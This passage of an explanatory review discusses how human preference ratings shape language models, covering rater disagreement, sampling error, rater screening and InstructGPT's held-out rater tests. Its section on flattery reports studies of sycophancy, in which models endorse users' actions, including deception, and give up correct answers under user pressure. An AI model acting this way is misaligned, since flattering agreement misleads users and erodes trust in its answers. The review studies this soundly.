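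Raters may disagree because they understand the question differently, in which case the developer should rewrite it. If they understand it in the same way but want different things, the developer might instead train models to suit different users.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this happens but don't measure how often. The similarity ratings in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* could be an example. People's scores barely changed when they saw a pair again, but different people agreed only modestly about whether two answers had a similar meaning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.329). They agreed much more about similarity of form (0.606). One possible reason is that each person had their own consistent idea of what counts as the same meaning.

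Researchers can use differential item functioning, a method from educational testing, to look for differences in how raters interpret "helpful". They take two groups of raters who give similar scores overall and check whether one group consistently scores a particular kind of answer higher, such as sympathetic answers. If it does, the groups probably understand the word differently. Interviewing raters about how they chose their scores would help to confirm this.

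Detailed guidelines, like NVIDIA's for HelpSteer3-Preference, reduce the problem by defining "helpful" for all raters. But the ratings then measure how well outputs meet the developer's definition, which may differ from what users want even if raters follow it perfectly.

### Does the model's reputation affect ratings?

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's opinion of a model depends on what they hear about it beforehand. Each of the 162 participants used one of six GPT or Claude models after reading a page that either described it accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker model from the same family. Some people, for example, used GPT-3.5 thinking it was GPT-5. Everyone did three tasks with the model: recreating a picture, writing a message for a job application and inventing funny acronyms.

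People who had read an inflated description of the model rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a scale from 1 to 7 before using it, compared with 4.79 among those who had read an unflattering one. The gap narrowed after they used the model but didn't close. The quality of their finished work depended on which model they had actually used, and the description had no significant effect on it.

Morabito and colleagues also examined why people changed their minds about a model. They measured impressions with two questionnaires, one on usefulness and ease of use and one on intelligence. Changes in these impressions had correlations of only −0.01 and 0.11 with the quality of the work, neither of them significant, but 0.47 and 0.50 with whether the model had met the person's expectations.

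The comparison somewhat understates how strongly quality correlates with other measures, because quality is hard to measure. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at about 0.30 with human raters' scores; human raters agreed with each other no better. Random error in a measure reduces its correlation with any other measure, multiplying it by the square root of the first measure's reliability. If the quality scores had a reliability of 0.30, a true correlation of 0.20 would show up as 0.20 × √0.30, or 0.11. The scores were not pure noise, however, because they detected differences between models.

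Morabito and colleagues conclude that user ratings, including those behind public leaderboards, measure users' expectations at least as much as they measure the model. Their experiment supports this for satisfaction surveys, where people know which product they are rating, but it didn't include comparisons between anonymous answers. The researchers recommend hiding the model's name as a precaution, though they note that users may sometimes recognise a model from its writing.

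### Length, style and confidence

LMArena is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two models, and vote for one of them, a tie or "both bad". Voters wrote the prompts themselves, so they don't have to guess what the user wanted. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 of these votes.

More than 1,000 of the prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of these cases, compared with 72.5% of all votes, even though the answers to greetings often barely differed. This looks much like the non-attitudes in PRISM.

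Jung and colleagues also studied 2,143 votes on mathematical questions with a definite answer. Both models were right in 67% of them, yet voters still chose a winner in 56% of those cases. This can be reasonable, since one correct answer may explain its steps better than another. The researchers had GPT-5.2 label the style of each answer. Of the winners, 50% were concise, 48% gave extra context or explanation, and 39% had a clear structure, such as steps or a table. They don't give the same shares for the losing answers, so we can't tell which style won votes.

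These figures show no sign that users simply reward length, and NVIDIA's raters for HelpSteer2 almost never rewarded it either. Extra length may also be useful or padding, depending on what the user needs. A student who wants to learn algebra needs the working, but someone splitting a restaurant bill only needs the total.

A confident tone may be more harmful, because it could make a false answer seem true. The six styles that Jung and colleagues labelled don't include confidence, so their results don't show whether it wins votes. A good test would give raters the same claims, some of them false, in both confident and hesitant wording.

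### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users, praise them and avoid contradicting them. In 2023 Sharma and others introduced tests of whether models abandon correct answers when users challenge them, and whether they praise work more if the user claims to have written it. According to Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), the study also provided evidence that human preference data can favour answers that agree with the user even when they are no more truthful. A preference model trained on such data would reward agreement, so the language model would learn to agree with users.

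*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving somebody. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own, people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, although its answers made them less inclined to behave considerately. According to research cited in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), users are unlikely to notice sycophancy, so asking raters to ignore it may not be enough.

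Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and tested how well each version stuck to the truth when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer.

| Instructions to the model | Accuracy after pressure from the user |
|---|---|
| Put accuracy ahead of agreement | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Be supportive and criticise gently | 44.7% |
| Agree with the user, even at the expense of accuracy | 8.7% |

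Without pressure, all four versions did about equally well on a test of general knowledge.

In the next stage, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the model without special instructions. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the model without special instructions, which already agreed with users' stated views at least 70% of the time.

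The ratings came from conversations about matters of opinion and the accuracy scores from factual questions, so the results don't show that people preferred false answers. The instructions changed the model's manner as well as how often it agreed, so participants may have disliked the way it disagreed.

Naveed and Fain also had 198 other people revise two emails with feedback from one of the versions. An AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5. Emails improved by 0.34 points with the accuracy-first version and 0.24 with the most sycophantic one, but the final emails didn't differ significantly once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first drafts. Short emails may be too easy a task to show the value of honest criticism. Some encouragement may also be useful if it persuades a nervous writer to finish.

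### Do users benefit more from answers they rate highly?

Mathematical questions allow a direct check, because an incorrect answer is rarely what the user needs. In 23% of the LMArena votes that Jung and colleagues studied, one model was right and the other wrong. Voters chose the correct answer in 74% of these cases. They made mistakes on problems with complex formulas and on precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots, which are hard to check by eye.

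Jung and colleagues used two AI models to determine which answers were correct, and left out questions on which the models disagreed. Those questions were probably some of the harder ones, so voters might do worse than 74% on a full set.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, ignoring ties, a 74% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05 points. A preference model trained on such votes would therefore score a correct answer only about one point above an incorrect one. Any stylistic feature that also won 74% of votes would raise the score by the same amount, and a language model might learn the style more easily than the mathematics.

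Checking an answer is harder still when the user lacks expertise. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), participants read chatbot answers to questions about abuse through technology, such as a partner secretly tracking someone's phone. They rated how confident they would feel following each answer and how difficult the advice would be to follow. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and answers in which experts found faults. The ratings did differ between chatbots, so participants were not scoring at random. People may be able to tell whether advice is easy to follow but not whether it leaves out something important.

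Ratings are better evidence of helpfulness when most of the benefit comes from enjoying the answer. If a parent asks for a bedtime story about a frog and the child loves it, the story was helpful, and the parent is a good judge of that. A paid rater is a worse judge, but can still tell whether the story is coherent and includes a frog.

Some harms only appear after a response has been rated. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort users' beliefs or values, or lead users to act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Among conversations on which users had left feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. People who choose to leave feedback may not be typical, and the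 risky conversations may not have led to harm. But Sharma and colleagues also found users who had sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A rater who scores a draft message as soon as it appears can't know how the recipient will react.

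## What can a pool of 40 raters establish?

InstructGPT's results rest on the judgments of a few dozen people, who stood in for many more users. How far their judgments apply to other people depends on how many raters there were and how OpenAI chose them.

### How OpenAI chose its raters

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test, and the team assessed them on four criteria:

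- how often they agreed with the researchers about which prompts and answers were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings
- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of answers
- how well they wrote their own answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7
- which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech about

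The team looked for about 75% agreement on the first two criteria and an average score of 6 on the third. These cutoffs were flexible, and the final choice was subjective. The team could not legally hire contractors by demographic characteristics, so the fourth criterion helped it cover a range of groups.

Nineteen raters answered a voluntary, anonymous survey about their backgrounds. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and seven other countries had one rater each. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and 17 had a university degree.

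These figures are a better guide to the raters who replied than to the whole pool. If the pool had exactly 40 members, 21 did not reply, so the share of the pool under 35 could be anywhere from 35% (if none of the 21 were under 35) to 88% (if all of them were).

Ouyang and colleagues kept the group of full-time raters small so that they could communicate closely with them. The researchers trained new raters, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. This should make raters more consistent, but it also makes their judgments less independent. If a researcher tells the chat room that a borderline joke is acceptable, all 40 raters may start to accept such jokes. The researchers acknowledged that they were training the model on their own preferences as well as the raters'.

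Most comparisons had only one rater, so Ouyang and colleagues couldn't tell which ones the raters would have disagreed about. They note that the average preference may be the wrong target when raters disagree. If a text mainly affects a minority group, for example, developers may want to give that group's judgments more weight.

### How Anthropic chose its raters

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic started with American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers assessed them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, rather than on their agreement, because they expected good writers to be better judges of answers.

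They also hired people through Upwork after similar checks. The core group eventually had around 30 members, about half from each website, but the Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons.

Bai and colleagues tried asking crowdworkers to review each other's conversations. Workers who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the answers in those conversations were harder to choose between. Selecting workers for agreement could have removed some of the most useful ones.

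Anthropic's crowdworkers weren't a random sample of users. The researchers preferred American workers because spot-checks suggested that other workers' data was worse, though they did not study this systematically. Good writers may also prefer different answers than people who find writing difficult do.

### Sampling error and selection

Results from 40 raters can differ from those of the whole population of users because of sampling error or selection. Sampling error is due to chance. Two groups of 40 people drawn at random would give slightly different results, and larger groups would differ less.

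Some kinds of people are more likely than others to join the pool, so the results may be consistently wrong in the same direction. Hiring more people in the same way does not correct this. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on a conversational model, reports that 116 people took part in its safety ratings, almost three times as many as in InstructGPT's pool. Yet its crowdworkers included a disproportionate number of people aged 25 to 34 and, according to the paper, may not fully reflect the model's users.

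Formulas for sampling error assume that the raters are a representative sample of a larger set of possible raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a study of essay marking, makes this assumption explicitly. It is useful to calculate the sampling error on this assumption first, then consider what happens when it fails.

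### How precise is a difference between two models?

Suppose raters score two models' answers to the same prompts from 1 to 7. For each prompt, a rater's score for model B is subtracted from their score for model A, and the average of these differences is A's lead. If the raters do equal amounts of work, and so many ratings cover each prompt, the variance of the lead is

variance = (rater SD)²/R + (prompt SD)²/N + (residual SD)²/n

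SD stands for standard deviation. R is the number of raters, N is the number of prompts, and n is the number of paired ratings, each covering both models' answers to one prompt.

The rater SD measures how much A's lead varies from person to person. A rater who likes short answers might give A a lead of 0.8 points, while another gives it 0.2. The prompt SD measures how much the lead varies between prompts, since A may be better at stories and B at summaries. The residual SD covers everything else, such as wavering, carelessness and a rater's reaction to a particular joke. Rater offsets cancel when the same person scores both models, so they don't appear in the formula.

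As an illustration, let the three standard deviations be 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 points. There are 1,000 prompts and 3,000 paired ratings, so three people judge each prompt. With 40 raters, the variance is

0.3²/40 + 1.0²/1,000 + 1.5²/3,000 = 0.00225 + 0.00100 + 0.00075 = 0.00400

The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is the square root of this, or 0.063 points.

| Raters | Variance from raters | Variance from prompts and residual | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
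|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01800 | 0.00175 | 0.14 | ±0.28 |
| 40 | 0.00225 | 0.00175 | 0.06 | ±0.12 |
| 400 | 0.00023 | 0.00175 | 0.04 | ±0.09 |

Going from five raters to 40 more than halves the standard error, even though the number of ratings stays the same. Going from 40 to 400 helps less, because about 44% of the variance with 40 raters comes from the prompts and the residual, and extra raters don't reduce that. The margin for five raters should be wider, since five people give only a rough idea of how much raters differ.

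More ratings from the same people don't reduce the variance due to raters. If the 40 raters judged an unlimited number of prompts, the other two terms would vanish, but the standard error would still be √0.00225, or 0.047. That is slightly higher than the standard error with 400 raters and only 3,000 ratings. With five raters, the standard error could never fall below 0.134.

A large pool can also give estimates no more precise than a small one's if a few people supply most of the ratings. When workloads are unequal, R becomes the effective number of raters, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of the ratings. If 20 people each supply 4% of the ratings and a very large number of others supply the remaining 20%, the effective number is at most 1/(20 × 0.04²), or about 31. Bai and colleagues' data was divided roughly this way at the start, so knowing how many people contributed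 would not be enough to judge its precision.

Researchers in educational testing use similar calculations, called D-studies, to decide how many raters and questions to use. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot study to see where the variance comes from. The developer should hire more raters if most of it comes from raters, but a wider range of prompts will help more if most of it comes from prompts.

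### Are the illustrative values realistic?

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated these sources of variation from six sets of human ratings of machine-written text, then chose a low-variance and a high-variance scenario for simulations. The paper's ratings ran from 0 to 1, so the table multiplies its figures by 6 to match a 1 to 7 scale. The table also multiplies the paper's residual by √2, because the paper gives it for single scores and the formula uses the difference between two scores.

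| Source of variation | Illustration | Low variance | High variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Prompts | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Residual | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Card and colleagues describe the high-variance scenario as typical of most of their datasets, so 0.3 may be too low an estimate of the differences between raters. With the high-variance figures, the standard error for 40 raters rises from 0.06 to about 0.11.

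A study's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. A study has 80% power at the usual 5% significance level when the true lead is about 2.8 standard errors. With 40 raters, that is 0.18 points in the illustration and 0.32 points in the high-variance scenario.

Many published studies could detect only much larger differences. Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons from papers at a 2019 conference on language technology. Of these, 69% used 100 or fewer items, and three people typically rated each item. In the high-variance simulations, a study with three raters and 100 items had too little power to detect a difference below 0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 1.2 points on the 1 to 7 scale. The formula gives a similar 1.15 points, mostly because of the variance from having only three raters.

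Steen and Markert, too, found that power dropped sharply when only a few people did all the judging, in simulated studies with 100 documents, three judgments per summary and between three and 75 raters. Of the 37 published studies in their survey that gave the number of raters, 25 used five or fewer.

More prompts can still help once there are enough raters. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), a study of how people evaluate news summaries, the statistical power to detect small differences between systems was only about 0.20 with 100 articles and around 0.50 with 500.

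Steen and Markert found that, for a fixed number of judgments, having one person judge each summary was better than having several people judge the same one. In the illustration, spreading the 3,000 paired ratings over 3,000 prompts instead of 1,000 would cut the standard error for 40 raters from 0.063 to 0.058. InstructGPT's use of one rater per comparison was therefore a reasonable way to compare models on a limited budget, even though it hid disagreement between raters.

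AI judges could reduce the number of human ratings a study needs. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes having an AI judge score every answer while people score only some of them. More of the human ratings would go to the kinds of answers where the AI's scores predict people's judgments poorly. But if only five people provide the ratings used to correct the AI's scores, the result still depends on what those five like.

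### Views that a small pool can miss

An average can be precise and still miss what a minority thinks. Suppose 40 people chosen at random judge the same joke, and none of them finds it offensive. If a share p of the population would object, the chance of finding no objectors among 40 people is (1 − p)⁴⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is 7.2%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the result is compatible with up to 7.2% of people objecting, which would be 72,000 people in a service with a million users.

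The same formula gives the chance that a random pool contains nobody from a particular group.

| Group's share of the population | Missing from 5 raters | Missing from 40 raters | Missing from 400 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 67% | 2% |
| 5% | 77% | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 59% | 1.5% | Under 0.1% |

A pool of 40 would contain, on average, two people from a group that makes up 5% of the population, but 13% of such pools would contain none and another 27% only one. One person isn't enough to show what the group thinks, because that person's tastes may not be typical.

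The 7% figure also requires all 40 people to judge the same answer. If only one person judges it, as with most of InstructGPT's comparisons, their approval is very weak evidence that few others would object. Even if 95% of the population objected, there would be a 5% chance of picking someone who didn't.

### Why screening makes these figures too favourable

These calculations assume that raters are selected at random, but screening candidates for agreement with researchers is non-random by design. It usefully removes careless candidates, but it can also remove careful ones whose preferences differ from the researchers'.

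Suppose candidates must agree with the researchers on at least 38 of 50 comparisons, just above 75%. Most people agree with them 80% of the time, while a group that makes up 5% of candidates agrees 70% of the time because its members like different answers. About 81% of the majority would pass, but only 22% of the minority. The minority's share of successful candidates would fall to

(0.05 × 0.22) / (0.05 × 0.22 + 0.95 × 0.81) = 1.4%

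The chance that a pool of 40 contains nobody from this group would then be about 56%, up from 13%. The real effect may have been smaller, because OpenAI used flexible cutoffs and also considered which groups candidates knew about. But nobody can calculate it without knowing who failed the test.

Screening also makes the margin of error look smaller than it is. Raters who all agree with the researchers tend to agree with one another, which lowers the estimated rater SD. The result is therefore more precise for people who would pass the test, but it provides no evidence about people who would fail it.

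Suppose model A's lead among people who would pass the test is 0.2 points larger than its lead among all users. With the sampling error from the illustration, the typical error for 40 raters is then √(0.063² + 0.2²), or 0.21 points. With 400 raters it would still be 0.20. Hiring 360 more people through the same test would barely reduce the error, but changing the test might reduce it a lot.

Shared instructions can have the same effect. If they make every rater value caution more than users do, the cautious model gets an advantage, and adding raters who follow the same instructions won't remove it.

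### How many people should judge each item?

To measure disagreement, developers need several people to judge the same item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) used simulations to estimate how many, for models that predict people's ratings of, for example, how toxic a comment is.

The researchers' sources included Stanford Toxicity, which contains 107,620 comments rated on a five-point scale, and the test set of MultiDomain Agreement, which contains 3,057 tweets that people judged for offensiveness. Both have five ratings per item. The researchers fitted statistical distributions to the real ratings and used them to generate ratings from simulated raters. They also generated outputs from a nearly perfect model and a slightly worse one, then checked whether a test could tell the two models apart.

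A test that compared models by their average error on 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings per item to find a significant difference. That makes 25,000 ratings, far more than most studies collect. For a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item on fewer items could be worthwhile. A test that instead counted the items on which each model was closer to people's average rating worked better with more items and fewer ratings of each.

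This seems to contradict Steen and Markert's advice to collect one judgment per summary, but their advice is for comparing average scores. Errors on different summaries partly cancel in an average, so a researcher doesn't need an accurate score for each summary. To check a prediction, the researcher does need to know what people think of each item.

Suppose people's true average rating for a comment is 3.0, one model predicts 3.0 and another predicts 3.3. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the average of a sample of ratings will be closer to the worse prediction 37% of the time with five ratings, 23% with 25 and 7% with 100.

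Homan and colleagues' figure of 25 ratings per item doesn't mean that a pool of 25 people is large enough, because they didn't model who gave each rating in their simulations. That is reasonable if different people judge every item. In practice, the same people usually judge many items, so a harsh rater lowers the scores of all of them. The researchers also point out that their method covers sampling error but not bias in who takes part.

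Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for which ratings came from the same person. Their most useful dataset for this was DICES, in which all 123 raters judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They also used Stanford Toxicity, in which the same group of people rated a batch of 20 comments, and D3code, which has raters in 21 countries.

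They repeatedly drew items and raters at random from the real data, allowing repeats, instead of fitting distributions. In one version for DICES, they drew a set of raters and used those raters' ratings for every conversation. In another, they drew raters separately for each conversation, which lost the link between one rater's ratings of different conversations. For Stanford Toxicity, they kept that link within each batch.

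They then compared a model whose outputs followed the human ratings with one in which they had randomly changed 30% of the outputs. The table shows the smallest total number of ratings they tried that produced a significant difference, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that total. Average error compares the distributions of labels, while accuracy compares the most common label for each item.

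| Dataset and measure | Ignoring who gave each rating | Keeping each person's ratings together |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, average error | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item |
| Stanford Toxicity, average error | 500 ratings, 9 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |
| Stanford Toxicity, accuracy | 500 ratings, 1 per item | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item |

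Ignoring who gave each rating made the evidence look stronger than it was. For accuracy on DICES, the p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good) was 0.019 when the simulation ignored raters' identities and 0.045 when it kept track of them. When the researchers changed only 20% of the outputs, 25,000 ratings were enough for a significant difference in accuracy if the simulation ignored identities, but 50,000 were not enough if it kept track of them.

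Pandita and colleagues recommend that people who create evaluation datasets consider having more raters judge each item, but their exact numbers are less certain. Stanford Toxicity has only five ratings per comment, so a simulation with 20 per comment has to reuse them and can't show what 15 new people would have thought. The researchers acknowledge that this is a poor substitute for collecting more ratings. The DICES figure of 100 raters per item comes from real differences among 123 people, but with a total of 1,000 ratings, it leaves only ten conversations. Those might be enough to detect random changes to a model's outputs, but they can't cover everything users ask about.

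These studies were about toxicity, offensiveness and safety, and their models predicted ratings instead of writing answers, so we can't use their numbers to decide how many people should compare two stories. But they show that a dataset needs to record who gave each rating, because otherwise nobody can calculate how much the result depends on a few people.

### Which differences are large enough?

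A pool of 40 raters is too small to show which of two closely matched models people prefer. Suppose one model's win rate against the other varies between raters with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Even with unlimited prompts, the average for 40 raters would have a standard error of 10/√40, or 1.6 points. If the pool preferred the first model 52% of the time, a different 40 people could easily prefer the other.

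InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 was 85 ± 3%, which is 35 points above a tie. If the ±3 points don't already include differences between raters, adding them under the same assumption would widen the margin of error only to about ±4 points, so sampling error can't plausibly account for the lead.

Selection bias would also have to be extreme to reverse the result. If the pool's preferences represented only half of users, the other half would have to prefer GPT-3's outputs 85% of the time for the two models to tie overall. It's hard to believe that half of users would so strongly prefer a model that often failed to follow the instruction, even though people disagree about what makes an answer good.

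The comparison also used one set of instructions, which put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. Ouyang and colleagues say they aimed to show that they could train a model to suit a specific group of people for a specific application. Forty raters are enough to show a large improvement by the standard those raters applied.

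## Did InstructGPT's results hold for raters who supplied no training data?

A model trained on a small group's work can learn the group's habits instead of the task. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for this problem in three datasets written by crowdworkers. OpenBookQA contains 5,457 multiple-choice science questions by 84 people, one of whom wrote 24% of them. CommonsenseQA contains about 11,000 questions by 132 people. MNLI contains about 400,000 pairs of sentences by 380 people, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

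The researchers set aside the examples of five people who had each written only a few. They trained BERT, an early language model, on the rest and tested it on the five people's examples. They compared its accuracy on those examples with its accuracy on a random test set of the same size, then repeated the procedure with four more groups of five writers.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy with unseen writers, in percentage points (five groups) |
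|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −23.3, −19.4, −14.7, −13.7, −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | −9.5, −6.1, +1.6, +1.8, +6.5 |
| MNLI | −4.6, −1.5, −1.1, +0.5, +2.5 |

The 23-point drop is imprecise, because that group wrote only about 44 questions and ten of them would account for all of it. But accuracy on OpenBookQA fell for all five groups, which is unlikely to be due to chance. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for some groups and rose for others.

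To check whether the unseen writers had just written harder questions, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training data, removing other examples to keep the total the same. If difficulty were the only cause, accuracy should have stayed low. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, it rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the five most prolific writers, so the model had been doing worse because it hadn't learned those writers' habits. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed, perhaps because the dataset is so large and its writers contributed more evenly. The researchers recommend that nobody who writes training examples also write test examples.

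### Why judging is different from writing

The questions people write reflect their habits. If one writer always makes the correct option the longest, a model can learn to recognise that writer's style and pick the longest option without using any science. Geva and colleagues found that models could often recognise writers from their examples alone, and that including the writer's identity with each OpenBookQA question raised the model's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%.

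Unlike a writer, a rater who chooses between two outputs usually leaves no trace in the text, because a customer wrote the prompt and a language model wrote both answers. The preference model can learn only what its raters like on average, and with 40 raters, each one shifts that average only slightly. Accuracy should therefore fall less for held-out raters than for unseen writers.

InstructGPT's training raters wrote about a fifth of the prompts used to train the preference model (6,623 of 33,207). They also wrote the roughly 13,000 example answers that the language model learned to imitate before any preference training. InstructGPT's style therefore comes partly from the people who later judged it, and they may have liked answers that resembled their own. An evaluation by the training raters alone couldn't rule this out.

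### Held-out raters compare the finished models

Ouyang and colleagues had their training raters and the unscreened held-out raters judge outputs from GPT-3, from the model trained only to imitate raters' answers, and from InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The researchers then calculated how often raters preferred each model's outputs to those of the largest imitation model, a baseline chosen because its performance was near the middle.

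All the prompts came from new customers. Some had written them for early InstructGPT models and others for GPT-3. Including both kinds was important because GPT-3 users tend to write the beginning of a text for the model to continue, such as a list of baby names that stops after "2. Theo". A test of only direct instructions would have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

The held-out raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training raters did. All the InstructGPT models beat GPT-3 by a wide margin, and the held-out raters' average 1 to 7 scores largely followed the same pattern. Ouyang and colleagues show the win rates in a bar chart but don't give the percentages in the text. They report an 85% win rate in direct comparisons with GPT-3, but don't give a separate figure for held-out raters.

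The held-out raters also preferred InstructGPT, and this result is more convincing because they were not screened. The screening may have favoured people who shared the researchers' tastes, which could explain why the training raters preferred it.

GPT-3 is a weak baseline, however, because it often fails to do what the user asks. The imitation model is a better baseline for testing preference training. It and InstructGPT both learned from the raters' example answers, so most of the difference between them should come from InstructGPT's later training on preferences. Ouyang and colleagues report that raters preferred InstructGPT to the imitation model 73.4 ± 2% of the time, but they don't give a separate figure for held-out raters. They describe held-out raters' rankings as similar to those of the raters who supplied training data, but they explicitly claim a large lead among held-out raters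 only over GPT-3.

A few held-out raters would be enough to show that new people prefer InstructGPT, but it would take many more to show that they prefer it as often as the raters who supplied training data. If win rates vary between raters as much as in the earlier example (a standard deviation of 10 points), ten held-out raters would give a 95% margin of error of about ±7 points, even with unlimited prompts. A true win rate of 80% among new raters would then be hard to distinguish from 85%.

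### Preference models face a fifth group of raters

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether preference models could predict the choices of new raters. They divided the training raters into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data, or about eight people per group if everyone did the same amount of work. They trained a preference model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. They repeated this with three random seeds, which set the random choices made during training, so that the result would depend less on any single run.

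The preference models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out group with 69.6 ± 0.9%. The loss of 2.8 points is easier to interpret as a share of the accuracy above chance, since guessing would give 50%:

(72.4 − 69.6) / (72.4 − 50) = 2.8 / 22.4 = 0.125

The models' accuracy above chance was about one eighth lower for the new raters. If the margins are 95% confidence intervals and the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(0.9² + 0.4²), or about 1.0 point. The drop is then between 1.8 and 3.8 points, or 8% to 17% of the accuracy above chance.

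Some raters are harder to predict than others, perhaps because they are careless or compare outputs that are closer in quality. Geva and colleagues had to check for this problem, which rotating the groups partly avoids. Every rater here was in the training groups four times and in the held-out group once, so an unpredictable rater should lower both averages. The gap between the averages is therefore more trustworthy than either average alone.

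The preference models also predicted held-out raters' choices nearly as well as one rater's choices predicted another's. Two training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, three points more often than the models agreed with a held-out rater. This comparison is rough because the two figures may come from different sets of output pairs.

A preference model can be almost as accurate for new raters as for its training raters even when raters' tastes differ. Suppose half the raters in every group prefer short answers and half prefer long ones. On pairs that differ only in length, a model without information about the rater's identity would be right half the time, both for training raters and for new ones. Its accuracy wouldn't drop for new raters, but it would be useless on those pairs. The five-group test measures only how far the model has fitted particular raters, not how well it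 serves people with different tastes.

The average can also hide a rater whom the model predicts very badly. If the model were right 72% of the time for seven raters and 52.8% of the time for an eighth, its average accuracy would be 69.6%, assuming equal numbers of comparisons. The average would be the same if the model were right 69.6% of the time for every rater. Developers would want to distinguish these cases, because in the first, one rater in eight would get little benefit from a model trained to please the others.

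### Why new raters can like a model that predicts them less well

New raters can prefer InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as training raters do, even though the preference model predicts new raters' choices less accurately, because the two tests involve different kinds of comparisons. Most of the outputs in the preference data came from imitation models, and some came from models that had already had preference training, so raters were often choosing between answers of similar quality. The difference in quality between InstructGPT's and GPT-3's answers was much larger.

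One published example is a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing assignments, none about a frog. InstructGPT wrote a story about a frog looking for a way to travel through time. The researchers picked this prompt to illustrate the difference, but nearly any rater who wanted a story would choose InstructGPT's answer. If two imitation models had each written a passable frog story, one funny and one solemn, the choice would depend much more on the rater. A preference model could often mispredict that choice for new raters, even if those raters still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3.

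A preference model can improve a language model without being right every time. Suppose a developer uses it to pick the better of two answers to each of 1,000 prompts. At the accuracies in the five-group test, raters who supplied training data would agree with about 724 of its picks, and new raters with about 696. Both groups would benefit because they would prefer the chosen answer much more often than the rejected one.

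Reinforcement learning is riskier than picking between two answers, because it keeps changing the language model to get higher scores. If the training raters liked cautious answers more than most people do, the language model could become more and more cautious, and new raters might dislike the result much more than we'd expect from a 2.8-point loss in accuracy. The five-group test couldn't detect this, because it measured the accuracy of predictions about existing outputs.

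The held-out raters' verdict is valuable because they judged models that had been through reinforcement learning. But Ouyang and colleagues trained all their InstructGPT models with a single preference model, based on data from the whole training pool. A more direct test would be to train a language model with a preference model based on four groups, then ask the fifth group to compare its outputs with the imitation model's. If the fifth group liked the new model's outputs as much as the other four did, the lost accuracy would have done little harm.

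### What the tests leave open

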